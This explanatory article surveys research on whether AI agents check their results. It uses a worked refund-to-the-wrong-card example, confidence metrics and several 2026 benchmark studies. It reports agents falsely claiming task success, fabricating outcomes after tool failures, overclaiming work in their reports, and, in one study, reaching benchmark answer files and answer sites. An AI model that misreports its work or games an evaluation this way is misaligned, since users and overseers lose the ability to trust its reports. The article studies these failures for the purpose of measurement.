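# Robustness without Verification: Whether AI Agents Check Their Results against What the User Wanted

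## What robustness and verification mean for an agent

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task, such as answering customers, writing and repairing software or directing robots, over many steps by calling tools and reading what they return. Whether a user can leave an agent alone with a task depends partly on its robustness, the ability to keep succeeding when tools fail or conditions change. It also depends on verification, which means checking a result against what the user asked for. An agent can be quite robust and still verify very little. For example, it may work around a broken tool and then report a result it never checked.

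*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that repeatedly perceives its environment, keeps track of the task, decides, acts and adjusts to the feedback in pursuit of a goal. This excludes a script that runs the same sequence whatever happens and a single question put to a chatbot. The paper describes an agent built on a language model as a model plus a harness. The harness is the software around the model that selects the model's input, carries out its tool calls, stores its files and notes, and sets the rules for stopping. The paper divides the harness into six parts, one of which handles verification. A result may therefore go unchecked because the model never called for a check or because the harness never required one.

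An agent normally ends a run with a completion claim, which is a statement or signal that the task is done. A customer-service agent writes a closing message. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analyses AppWorld, a benchmark of errands in simulated personal apps, where the agent writes "success" or "fail" into a status field. Robot-controlling agents in *CodeActionBench* (2026) call a function named "done", with a short report and a yes-or-no flag for success. None of these claims changes the things the task was about.

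### A refund to the wrong card

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop: "I sent the headphones back last week. Please refund the $80 to the card I paid with." She paid with the card ending in 4417, but her account also has an older card, ending in 9052, which the shop's system still treats as her default. The agent finds the order, sees that the return has arrived, and calls the payment tool with the order number and the amount. After thirty seconds without an answer, the harness returns a timeout error. The agent calls the tool again, and this time the tool returns "success". The agent tells the customer that her $80 is on its way and closes the case. But the money has gone to the card ending in 9052, because the agent's call didn't specify a card and the payment system used the default.

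The timeout is an explicit fault, meaning one that is signaled to the agent, here by an error message. A silent fault returns something that looks normal but is wrong or incomplete, as when the payment system returned "success" for a refund to the wrong card. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, makes the same distinction in an experiment on tool-using agents. The loud failures are a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter, each of which gives the agent an error string. For the quiet failure, Kraishan lets the call succeed but alters the content without changing its format, for instance by moving a number by 20 to 60 percent or dropping an item from a list. An agent can read an error string without knowing anything about the task, but to catch a wrong number it needs some expectation of the right one. The difference also shows in what agents tell their users. *Fabrication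 After Tool Failure* (2026) finds that agents report a failure honestly when it is explicit in the tool's response, and that most of the fabrication it measures comes from cases in which they have to infer the failure.

A timeout doesn't fit neatly among the explicit faults, because the agent can learn from it that no answer arrived, but not whether the refund went out. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, distinguish the response channel, which is what the agent sees, from the effect channel, which is what happened on the server. If the first refund went through and only the acknowledgement was lost, a retry pays the customer a second time and also returns "success". Retrying, the obvious way to handle an explicit fault, has then produced a silent one. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect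 LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) also criticizes blind retrying for repeating bookings, payments and messages.

### Three levels of check

An action check tests whether one step did what it should have done. After the timeout, it would look in the shop's payment ledger for a refund on this order before the agent paid again. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues express the test as a postcondition, a condition that must hold after an operation if the operation succeeded. S′ is the state of the world after the action, and C(S′) equals 1 if S′ shows every effect the action should have had, and 0 otherwise. Their verifier can also return "unknown", because many databases take a while to show a change and an immediate read may find the old state. The condition must also be complete, because a test that only checks whether a refund record exists will pass a record with the wrong amount.

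A careful action check would have prevented a double payment, but it would still have approved the refund to card 9052. The agent requested an $80 refund on this order without specifying a card, so the result matched the request.

An outcome check compares the final state of the world with the task as stated. The customer asked for the card she paid with, which the order record identifies as 4417, but the ledger shows 9052, so the check fails. This check needs the original instruction, the order record, and some view of everything the run changed, which is more than the action check needed. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that users delegate to agents, includes a test of whether the agent inappropriately altered unrelated records, which in the shop would mean somebody else's order.

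Timing also matters, because a service can accept a request before completing it. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, study agents that copy and delete files across several storage sites. They set a deadline for each task and sample the state of the service until then. Some of their models gave a site's everyday label where the service needed an internal identifier. The service accepted the call and its health signals stayed green, but the target state did not change. This failure is similar to the refund example. Orzechowski and colleagues also point out that the guarantee covers only the condition someone wrote. In the refund example, a check that omits the card number would not detect a wrong card.

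An intent check tests whether the result is what the user wanted, including what the instruction left unsaid. If the customer's message were instead "Please refund me the $80", a refund to 9052 would follow the instruction and pass the outcome check. It would fail an intent check, because she expects the money back where it came from, and she closed the 9052 account in the spring. Neither the instruction nor the ledger mentions the closure. The agent would need to know how refunds customarily work, or ask her. The money goes to the same wrong account under either wording, but an outcome check can find the error only under the original one.

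Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, note that agent researchers use the word "verification" loosely, for self-critique, confidence estimates, the reranking of answers and formal proof. They propose a ladder of three checks taken from software testing: a unit check on a single step, an integration check on the assembled intermediate results, and an acceptance check on the final answer against the request. The acceptance check is an outcome check, but none of the three tests whether the request captured what the person wanted.

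Afoud and Wu also require that the verdict come from a component other than the one that produced the work, and that the agent not be free to ignore it. These requirements are separate from the level of the check. The refund agent could have found its error by running an outcome check on itself, opening the ledger before writing to the customer, but nothing required it to do so.

### Older distinctions from software engineering

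Software engineers distinguished correctness from robustness long before language models existed. Bertrand Meyer, who developed design by contract (a method in which programmers state what each routine requires and what it must deliver), defines both in the textbook chapter *Software quality*. Correctness is the ability of software to perform its tasks as its specification defines them. Robustness is the ability "to react appropriately to abnormal conditions". Meyer counts a condition as abnormal if the specification does not cover it, regardless of whether it is desirable, so mistyped input is a normal case if the designers planned for it. Extending the specification to cover a condition therefore turns a question of robustness into one of correctness. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, calls the combination of correctness and robustness reliability.

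This scheme is hard to apply to agents because they work from so little specification. The refund agent has a sentence or two from a customer and some general instructions from the shop. Researchers therefore often use a cruder measure. They run a set of tasks normally, run it again under perturbation (a deliberate change to the agent's instructions, tools or surroundings), and measure robustness as the share of the normal success rate that the agent keeps. An agent that completes 70 of 100 tasks in normal conditions and 63 with added timeouts has kept 90% of its normal success rate. Kraishan cautions that two undisturbed runs of the same task often end in different states, so a drop counts as an effect of the fault only if it exceeds that ordinary variation.

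This measure differs from Meyer's definition in how it would treat the refund. When a case arises that the specification doesn't address, Meyer wants the system to avoid catastrophe, and a suitable error message or a clean stop is enough. An agent that wrote "the payment system is not answering and I cannot confirm your refund" would be robust by Meyer's standard but would count as a failure on a success-rate benchmark. The agent that retried until something returned "success" could well count as a recovery, depending on the oracle, which is whatever decides independently of the agent whether the result is correct. If the oracle checks for a refund of $80 but doesn't check the card, the benchmark records a success.

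The other distinction, between verification and validation, comes from Barry Boehm. *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010), a set of university lecture slides, reproduces his 1984 definitions. Verification determines whether the products of one phase of development fulfil the requirements set in the previous phase. Validation evaluates the software at the end of development to ensure that it complies with the software requirements. These definitions sound rather alike, and Boehm's informal versions are clearer. Verification is "building the product right" and validation is "building the right product". GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* connects validation with understanding what the customer intends, and verification with satisfying it.

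Action checks and outcome checks are verification in this sense because they compare the work with an existing requirement. An intent check is validation. The two are unusually close together in an agent, because the agent itself turns the request into requirements and carries them out, perhaps within a minute. If it misreads the request, every test it derives from that misreading will pass.

### What a completion claim is worth

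We can describe a finished run by whether the task succeeded, according to the oracle, and whether the agent claimed that it did. For example, an agent might complete 70 of 100 tasks and claim success on all 70. It might fail the other 30 but claim success on 24 of those as well.

| | Agent claims completion | Agent makes no such claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task succeeded | 70 (true success) | 0 (unreported success) | 70 |
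| Task failed | 24 (false success) | 6 (unclaimed failure) | 30 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

The refund belongs among the 24, which Advani calls cases of false success. One of Advani's examples is an airline agent that announces a $686 refund that does not appear in the database. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in this position as failing twice, first when the tool fails and again when the agent reports success without the evidence for it.

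There are no unreported successes here, but they do occur elsewhere. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents in simulated physical environments, some models reach the goal but keep navigating instead of reporting it. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) covers a related mismatch, in which a response reports failure or uncertainty although the state the user requested already holds, as when a refund goes through but its acknowledgement is lost.

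Call the four cells *a* (success, claimed), *b* (success, unclaimed), *c* (failure, claimed) and *d* (failure, unclaimed). Three rates follow:

- Share of failures claimed as successes: *c* / (*c* + *d*) = 24 / 30 = 80%.
- Share of claims that are false: *c* / (*a* + *c*) = 24 / 94 = 25.5%.
- Likelihood ratio of a claim: [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c* / (*c* + *d*)] = 100% ÷ 80% = 1.25.

The 80% is how often the agent claims success after failing. The 25.5% is the probability that a claim of success is false, which is what a user needs to know when deciding whether to believe one. The likelihood ratio measures how far a claim should move the user's opinion. Here, a claim is 1.25 times as likely after a success as after a failure. Before the message arrives, the odds of success are 70 to 30, or 2.33 to 1. Multiplying by 1.25 gives 2.92 to 1, so the claim raises the probability of success only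 from 70% to 74.5%. An agent that always claimed success would have a ratio of exactly 1, and its claims would carry no information. The invented agent's ratio is not far from that. The absence of a claim is far more informative, because the agent claims every success, so a run without a claim has certainly failed.

The share of false claims also depends on how hard the tasks are. If an agent with the same habits gets harder tasks, it might succeed on only 30 of 100. It then claims success on all 30 and on 56 of the 70 failures, so 56 of its 86 claims are false, or 65%. On easy tasks with 95 successes, 4 of its 99 claims are false. The likelihood ratio is 1.25 in every case. A low share of false claims may therefore show only that the tasks were easy.

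### Why published rates are hard to compare

Studies divide by different totals, so their percentages can't be reliably compared without checking the denominators. Orzechowski and colleagues report false passes, in which a policy accepts a task that missed its deadline, both as a share of all trials and as a share of the trials that missed the deadline. They report accepted completions that later readings contradict as a share of all accepted completions. With these three denominators, the same 24 runs of the invented tasks give rates of 24%, 80% and 25.5%.

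Advani divides by the number of failures, but on AppWorld counts only those in which the agent wrote an explicit status. Suppose that three of the six unclaimed failures ended with the word "fail" and the other three stopped without a status. The rate then rises from 80% to 24 in 27, or 89%, with no change in what the agent did. *CodeActionBench* counts correct claims, including honest reports of failure, over all 75 attempts. It lists attempts without a claim separately, since a run that hits its time limit leaves no final judgement to score. The invented agent is right in 76% of runs by that count if all six unclaimed failures were honest reports, and in 70% if all six ran out of time.

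The unit counted sometimes differs too. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) counts individual statements, so one report can contribute several. A report can be false about the work as well as the result. An overclaim is a report of work that the agent's own record shows it did not do. The refund agent would have overclaimed if it had added "I confirmed with your bank that the money arrived" with no call to the bank in its log.

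Researchers often test whether an outside monitor can pick out the false successes. The monitor may be a small statistical classifier or an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether another model's work succeeded. It gives each run a suspicion score, and researchers usually grade these scores by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the chance that the monitor gives a randomly chosen false success a higher score than a randomly chosen true success, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1. The invented tasks contain 24 × 70 = 1,680 pairs of one false and one true success, so a monitor that orders 1,344 of them correctly has an AUROC of 0.8.

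The agent's own claim can also serve as a crude score with two values. Pairing each of the 70 successes with each of the 30 failures gives 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs. The claim separates the 420 pairs that contain one of the six unclaimed failures and ties on the remaining 1,680. Counting each tie as half, the result is (420 + 840) / 2,100 = 0.6.

AUROC is convenient for comparing monitors across benchmarks because the proportion of failures in the sample does not in itself change it. It does depend on which cases the monitor has to tell apart. Advani's judges have to separate false successes from true ones on tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, and false successes from failures that the agent admitted on AppWorld.

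## Fifteen models tested on faults and on knowing when they failed

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured both how well agents recover from faults and how well they know when they have failed, using the same 15 models so that the two can be compared. The Princeton University researchers divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, a scheme they borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical engineering. Predictability concerns self-knowledge, meaning how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success.

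### The tests

The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between March 2024 and May 2026. The study tested each one on two benchmarks, GAIA and tau-bench. GAIA consists of questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, opening files and running code, and the oracle compares its short final answer with a known one. The study used the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set. In tau-bench, the predecessor of the tau2-bench that Advani used, the agent serves simulated airline customers, and the oracle compares the final state of the airline's database with the correct state. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Such errors especially distort the confidence results, because a wrong answer key makes an agent that solved the task look overconfident.

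GAIA also needed fixes. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, agents in earlier runs had access to a file that held the correct answer, and in many cases they went directly to websites that host GAIA's answers. The team blocked access to the file and these websites for the final version of the paper.

Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions. The researchers then tested three kinds of perturbation:

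- **Faults.** Software around the tools injected a fault into a call with probability 0.2, usually a timeout, a server error, a rate limit or a dropped connection.
- **Altered tool formats.** The tools accepted and returned the same information in a different form. A field called flight_number became flightNumber, for example, and 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM.
- **Paraphrased prompts.** The model GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the manner of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.

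After each task, the researchers gave the agent its full record and asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it was that the result was correct.

### How the scores work

The formula for fault robustness is

R_fault = min(Acc_fault / Acc₀, 1)

where Acc₀ is the success rate under normal conditions and Acc_fault is the success rate with faults. Because of the cap, an agent that happens to do better with faults scores 1. The scores for altered formats and paraphrases use the same ratio. An agent that completes 20% of its tasks with or without faults also scores 1.

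Calibration is the match between ratings and success rates. A well-calibrated agent completes about 80% of the tasks that it rates at 80. To measure this, the researchers sort the tasks into bins by rating and compute

P_cal = 1 − Σ_b (n_b / N) × |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

Here N is the number of rated tasks, n_b is the number in bin b, ȳ_b is their success rate, and c̄_b is their average rating, written as a fraction.

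Discrimination is the AUROC of the ratings, computed over pairs of one success and one failure:

P_AUROC = (pairs in which the success has the higher rating) / (n_succ × n_fail)

The denominator is the number of successes times the number of failures. The printed formula gives tied pairs no credit, but the standard AUROC, which the paper treats as equivalent, gives them half credit. The example below uses the standard AUROC.

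Suppose two agents each complete 70 of 100 tasks. Agent A rates every task at 70. Agent B rates its successes at 95 and its failures at 85.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the 70 successes | 70 | 95 |
| Rating of the 30 failures | 70 | 85 |
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.79 | 0.78 |

All of agent A's tasks fall in one bin, where the success rate and the average rating are both 0.7, so its calibration is perfect. But every pair of a success and a failure is a tie, so a user who wants to recheck the doubtful results can't tell which to check first. Agent B is far too confident about the tasks it fails. With bins ten points wide, its calibration is 1 − (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.85) = 0.71. Yet a user who rechecks everything rated below 90 will find all 30 failures without rechecking any successes.

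The Brier score in the last row is 1 minus the average squared difference between rating and outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Rabanser and colleagues use it as their overall score for predictability because it responds to both calibration and discrimination. In this example, the two agents' scores barely differ. An agent that gives a rating of 100 every time gets a Brier score and a calibration score that both equal its success rate, so a model can improve on both measures by succeeding more often, without getting better at judging its own work.

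### Results under perturbation

These are the values for five of the 15 models.

| Model | Success rate | Faults | Altered formats | Paraphrases | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GAIA** | | | | | | |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 13% | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
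| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63% | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| **tau-bench (26 tasks)** | | | | | | |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 21% | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60% | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

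Faults reduce most agents' success rates only slightly. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents keep at least 95% of their normal success rate under faults, and all 15 keep at least 91% with altered formats. The exception is GPT-5.2, which keeps only 62% under faults, though it lost nothing on tau-bench. Weak agents can also get a perfect score for fault robustness. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page lists a score of 1.00 on tau-bench for that model, the oldest in the study, although it completes only about a fifth of the tasks there.

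The agents probably saw far fewer faults than the fault probability of 0.2 suggests. In the paper's pseudocode, the software around the tool responds to a fault by retrying the call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, so only 0.2 × 0.105, or about 2%, of calls return a fault to the agent. If the experiments ran as the pseudocode is written, an agent that made ten calls would see no faults in about four runs out of five, and the high scores would be due in large part to the automatic retries.

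Most of the faults were also easy to recognise. Timeouts, server errors, rate limits and network failures, which are all explicit, made up 90% of them. Truncated and empty responses, which can be silent, made up 7%, or about one call in 700 after the retries. Rabanser and colleagues say that their perturbations cover a limited part of what deployed agents encounter and omit database migrations, new versions of a service and changed document layouts. Harsher perturbations in other studies do lower scores.

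Paraphrased requests lowered the agents' success rates more than technical failures did. On GAIA the agents kept between 66% and 100% of their normal success rate, and newer models generally did somewhat better. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical failures better than changes in wording. Part of the explanation may be that a misread request produces no error message. The structure of the task also matters. The researchers suggest that a rephrased request in tau-bench still leads to a small set of valid tool calls, whereas on GAIA a slightly different reading can lead the agent to a different search.

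Some of the variation may come from the paraphrases. The researchers told GPT-4o to preserve all the information, then filtered out only leftover formatting and very short outputs. One sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, but a paraphrase of it names Paris, which removes most of the puzzle.

### Results on confidence

Calibration improved across model generations. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.33 on tau-bench, which means its confidence ratings differed from its success rates by 67 percentage points on average. On the same tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 0.73 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.89. Rabanser and colleagues find the strongest calibration among the Claude models. Claude Opus 4.7 is the only model that consistently underrated itself on GAIA.

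Some of the improvement in Google's models comes from higher accuracy. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google gives Gemini 3.5 Flash a success rate of 80.8% and a calibration score of 0.81 on tau-bench, and 79.2% and 0.79 on GAIA. The model would have got the same calibration scores by reporting a confidence of 100 every time.

The researchers report that discrimination has generally improved on tau-bench. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page shows 0.72, up from Princeton's 0.57 for GPT-5.2. But Google's Pro models fell from 0.67 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 0.57 (Gemini 3.1 Pro). The researchers also tried setting aside the tasks with the lowest ratings, which should raise the success rate on the rest if the ratings are informative. For most models on tau-bench, this did no better than setting aside tasks at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest benefit. The samples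 are also small. An agent that completes 80% of 26 tasks fails only about five, so a few unusual cases can change its score a lot.

On GAIA, discrimination did not improve noticeably, and it fell in some of the newest models. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash, success rose from 47% to 79% and calibration from 0.63 to 0.79, but discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57. Claude 3 Haiku answers only 13% of the questions correctly and is severely overconfident, yet its confidence scores separate its correct answers from its wrong ones better than Gemini 3.5 Flash's do.

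Rabanser and colleagues suggest that open-ended web tasks are difficult in ways that a model can't easily anticipate. The drop may also reflect a change in the kind of failure. Some of a weak agent's failures are obvious, such as a search that found nothing. A stronger agent completes many of those tasks, and its remaining failures are more likely to be plausible wrong answers. The drop means that the newer model's ratings are a poor guide to which fifth of its answers is wrong, but not necessarily that it understands its own work less well.

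### What a requested rating can show

Agents give these ratings only when asked, after the work is over, and can reply only with a number. They cannot reopen a web page or look in the database, so the ratings are not the kind of check the refund agent should have made. Each rating depends on whatever checking the agent had already done, if any.

The questions also prompt the agent to consider things it might otherwise have ignored. On both benchmarks it has to consider whether it met any errors, and on GAIA it must also consider whether it verified the answer through several sources. In the refund example, the question about errors would remind the agent of the timeout, but its record would not show which card received the money. In the study itself, an LLM judge searched the tau-bench records for broken service rules, and the most frequent violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

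The rating can mislead in either direction as a measure of verification. An agent whose ratings are useless might still find its mistakes if it could check the database. Another might rate its failures low when asked but, without being asked, tell the customer that all is well. Rabanser and colleagues chose self-assessment because users of commercial models usually can't inspect a model's internal states, and a separate judge adds cost and delay. Their result is a fair estimate of what a business can learn by asking its agent, but the study doesn't measure how often the agent would have checked its work unprompted.

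### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues also answer the objection that measuring reliability separately is pointless because sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. They agree that an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and can truthfully rate every task at 100. But current models are far from always succeeding on realistic tasks, and the researchers expect new, harder benchmarks to keep it that way. When agents sometimes fail, two with the same success rate can be very different to work with.

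The study measures outcome consistency as (2p̂ − 1)² for each task, where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed, and averages this over all tasks. An agent that always completes the same 60 of 100 tasks scores 1, and its owner can learn which tasks not to give it. An agent that completes every task 60% of the time scores 0.04, and its owner can't predict which runs will fail.

This seems right for the models they tested, although stronger ones have appeared since. The objection is still partly right, because Gemini 3.5 Flash gets 21% of the GAIA questions wrong, compared with 53% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its users therefore see fewer than half as many errors, regardless of how informative its ratings are. But greater capability has not made the remaining errors easier to find. With a discrimination of 0.57, a user who rechecks the lowest-rated answers first will find the errors only slightly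 faster than one who rechecks in random order.

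## Faults that raise no error message

Most agents in the Princeton study did only slightly worse when faults occurred, but those faults were mostly explicit. An agent can also receive faulty information without any error message. A policy document may be out of date, a note from an earlier conversation may lack a figure, or a tool's description may be false. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models on faults of this kind, and all ten did worse.

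### Twelve ways to damage an agent's inputs

Xu and colleagues perturb four things that an agent relies on: the user's request, the written procedures for the task, the context from earlier conversation, and the tool descriptions. They damage each one by removing something the task needs, adding irrelevant material, or making something incorrect, which gives 12 kinds of perturbation. They illustrate these with a coding task.

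| Input | Missing | Redundant | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | No cache lifetime given | An old deployment request added | Wrong branch of the code named |
| Procedures | Approval condition left out | Obsolete review process kept | "Merge before test" |
| Carried-over context | Earlier error trace dropped | Talk about another project added | Setting credited to the wrong module |
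| Tool descriptions | Required argument hidden | Duplicate tools added | Tool's name misspelled |

The tasks come from two benchmarks. APEX-Agents contains assignments from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and allows partial credit. Toolathlon consists of long tasks across ordinary software applications, and each run either succeeds or fails. Each model attempted 25 tasks from each benchmark, once undisturbed and once under each of the 12 perturbations, for a total of 300 perturbed runs per model on each benchmark.

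A language model wrote the perturbations, and another rejected any that changed the goal or made the task unsolvable. If a perturbation removed necessary information, the agent could still succeed by finding it elsewhere or asking a simulated user. The first model's prompt forbade changing the value of any number, date or amount, so the "incorrect" inputs tend to contain wrong names and misleading directions rather than false figures.

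These are the normal scores of seven of the ten models, with the share of that score each one lost under perturbation.

| Model | APEX-Agents, normal | Loss | Toolathlon, normal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 5.7% | 34.0 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 15.8% | 32.0 | 11.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 4.4% | 32.0 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 | 23.6% |
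| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 43.1% | 12.0 | 40.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 27.4% | 16.0 | 55.6% |
| Average of all ten | 70.3 | 21.8% | 25.0 | 26.4% |

The premise that agents are robust needs qualifying. Agents cope well with many faults that raise an error message and soon pass, but these models had average losses of 21.8% and 26.4% of their normal performance when their inputs were incomplete, cluttered or wrong.

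Losses vary widely between models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has the highest normal score on APEX-Agents and also the largest loss. Kimi-K3 loses almost nothing there but more than a quarter of its score on Toolathlon. Some of this variation is probably chance, since each model attempted each undisturbed task only once. For example, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Max both have a perturbed score of 7.1 on Toolathlon. Their losses differ by 15 percentage points only because GLM-5.2 solved four of the 25 undisturbed tasks and Qwen3.8-Max solved three.

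More capable models tended to lose less, but the link is weak. Xu and colleagues compared the losses with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of capability, and found no statistically significant association on either benchmark. The three models with the highest index scores lost less than half as much as the others on average. But the two DeepSeek models, which are one point apart on the index, lost 4.4% and 46.6% on APEX-Agents.

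An earlier experiment with 24 models had similar results. In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) added noise to users' messages and tools' responses, and accuracy fell by 20.8% on average. Models that reason at length before acting were no more robust than the others, and in most settings they were somewhat less robust. Wang and colleagues saw these models treat the noise as a meaningful clue and build elaborate explanations around it.

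The most harmful perturbation in AgentPerturb depended on the tasks. On APEX-Agents, damaging the written procedures did the most harm. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more harm than any other perturbation. An agent may be able to recover that information only by asking the user.

### The missing multiple

One APEX-Agents task asks how much enterprise value an acquisition adds to the buyer. Enterprise value is the worth of a whole business, including its debt. Analysts often estimate it as a multiple of EBITDA, a company's earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. In this task, the company being bought has an EBITDA of $466 million, and the buyer pays 4.5 times that amount. The market values the buyer itself at 17.1 times its EBITDA. If the market applies the buyer's multiple to the acquired earnings as well, the value added in millions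 of dollars is

(17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6

In the perturbed version, Xu and colleagues deleted the 17.1 from a plan that the agent had inherited from an earlier conversation. The agent then reported

4.5 × 466 = 2,097.0

which is the price of the acquisition, not the value it adds.

The missing figure still appeared twice in the slide deck that came with the task, but the agent searched the deck only for the EBITDA. It could also have asked the user for the figure, since the scoring allowed for that. The agent dismissed the instruction to hold the buyer's multiples constant as irrelevant. No tool had failed, so there was nothing to retry. An outcome check could still have exposed the mistake, because the calculation doesn't use the buyer's multiples mentioned in the request.

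In another task, the agent has to decide whether a client's published profit-margin guidance requires an additional filing on Form 8-K, which US companies use to report important events to investors. The perturbed plan directed the agent to an internal policy note instead of earlier filings and precedents. The agent read a draft memo by the company's lawyers, but never opened the final memo or the matching precedent. It correctly worked out that the relevant rule covers only completed periods, but then deferred to the draft and wrongly answered that the client had to file.

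The agent was capable of the reasoning, since it had solved both tasks without perturbations. But when the tasks were perturbed, it looked only for what its plan mentioned.

### An audit of 30 failures

Xu and colleagues also read the full records of 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a perturbed task after solving the normal version. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that a value, conclusion or answer might be wrong. In two, it expressed a passing doubt. In the other, it stated a problem clearly but gave up without asking the user or rereading the source. It never suspected that its instructions, context or tools had been altered.

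The most common first mistake, in 13 of the 30 runs, was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later reasoning and the final answer. In the other 17 runs, the agent reversed a judgment, invented an identifier, wrote faulty code, left out a requirement or abandoned the task.

This evidence covers only one model, the one with the largest loss on APEX-Agents. Only ten of the 30 audited runs come from that benchmark, where the model's score fell by 41 points over 300 perturbed runs. If all 300 were scored, those ten account for at most about a twelfth of the fall. Some of the 30 might have failed without any perturbation. The audit also includes only failures, so we can't use it to estimate how often an agent noticed a problem and recovered.

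### A false description of a working tool

For one model, Hunyuan-3-High, Xu and colleagues broke down the damage to tool descriptions by type of edit. One false description was that a file reader could open only certain file types.

| Edit | Runs | Drop in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| False description of a tool | 19 | 21.1 points |
| Permitted action removed from a tool's list | 6 | 16.7 points |
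| Tool removed | 19 | 5.3 points |
| Nonexistent tool added | 23 | 4.3 points |

Xu and colleagues' explanation is that an agent easily notices a missing or nonexistent tool, whereas a tool with a false description still runs and returns no error. This makes sense, but the samples are very small. A drop of 21.1 points in 19 runs is a net loss of four successes, and each of the other three drops is a net loss of one. The groups also contain different tasks. Xu and colleagues call the comparison descriptive, and establishing the ranking would take many more runs.

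### Success rates under each kind of fault

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) compare explicit and silent faults more directly. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. In each test, one tool fails, and the fault is either explicit or silent and either transient or permanent. A transient fault affects only the first call, so the agent can recover by calling the tool again. If the fault is permanent, the agent must find another route or, if there is none, stop and report the problem.

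The researchers ran nine models with two prompts. The ordinary prompt tells the agent to complete every part of the task and doesn't mention faults. The other warns that tools may fail, asks the agent to consider whether the returned data make sense, and tells it to stop if no approach works. The table below shows success rates for three of the models, with the ordinary prompt's result before each arrow and the warning prompt's result after it.

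| Model | No fault | Explicit, transient | Explicit, permanent | Silent, transient | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 49 → 76% | 27 → 40% | 6 → 28% | 6 → 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70% | 68 → 71% | 35 → 47% | 12 → 26% | 10 → 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 60 → 65% | 30 → 43% | 7 → 43% | 9 → 34% |

With the ordinary prompt, silent faults reduce success to 12% or less for all three models. Zhu and colleagues designed these faults so that common sense would expose them. For example, a price might be negative, or a list of two items might come with a total of ten. A plausible wrong price would presumably be harder to catch.

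Part of the weakness comes from the ordinary prompt, which requires the agent to finish the task even when the correct response is to stop. On tasks with only one route, Gemini 3.1 Pro handled 5% of the permanent silent faults correctly with the ordinary prompt and 54% with the warning that tools might fail. It evidently could recognise many of the bad results, but seldom acted on them without the warning.

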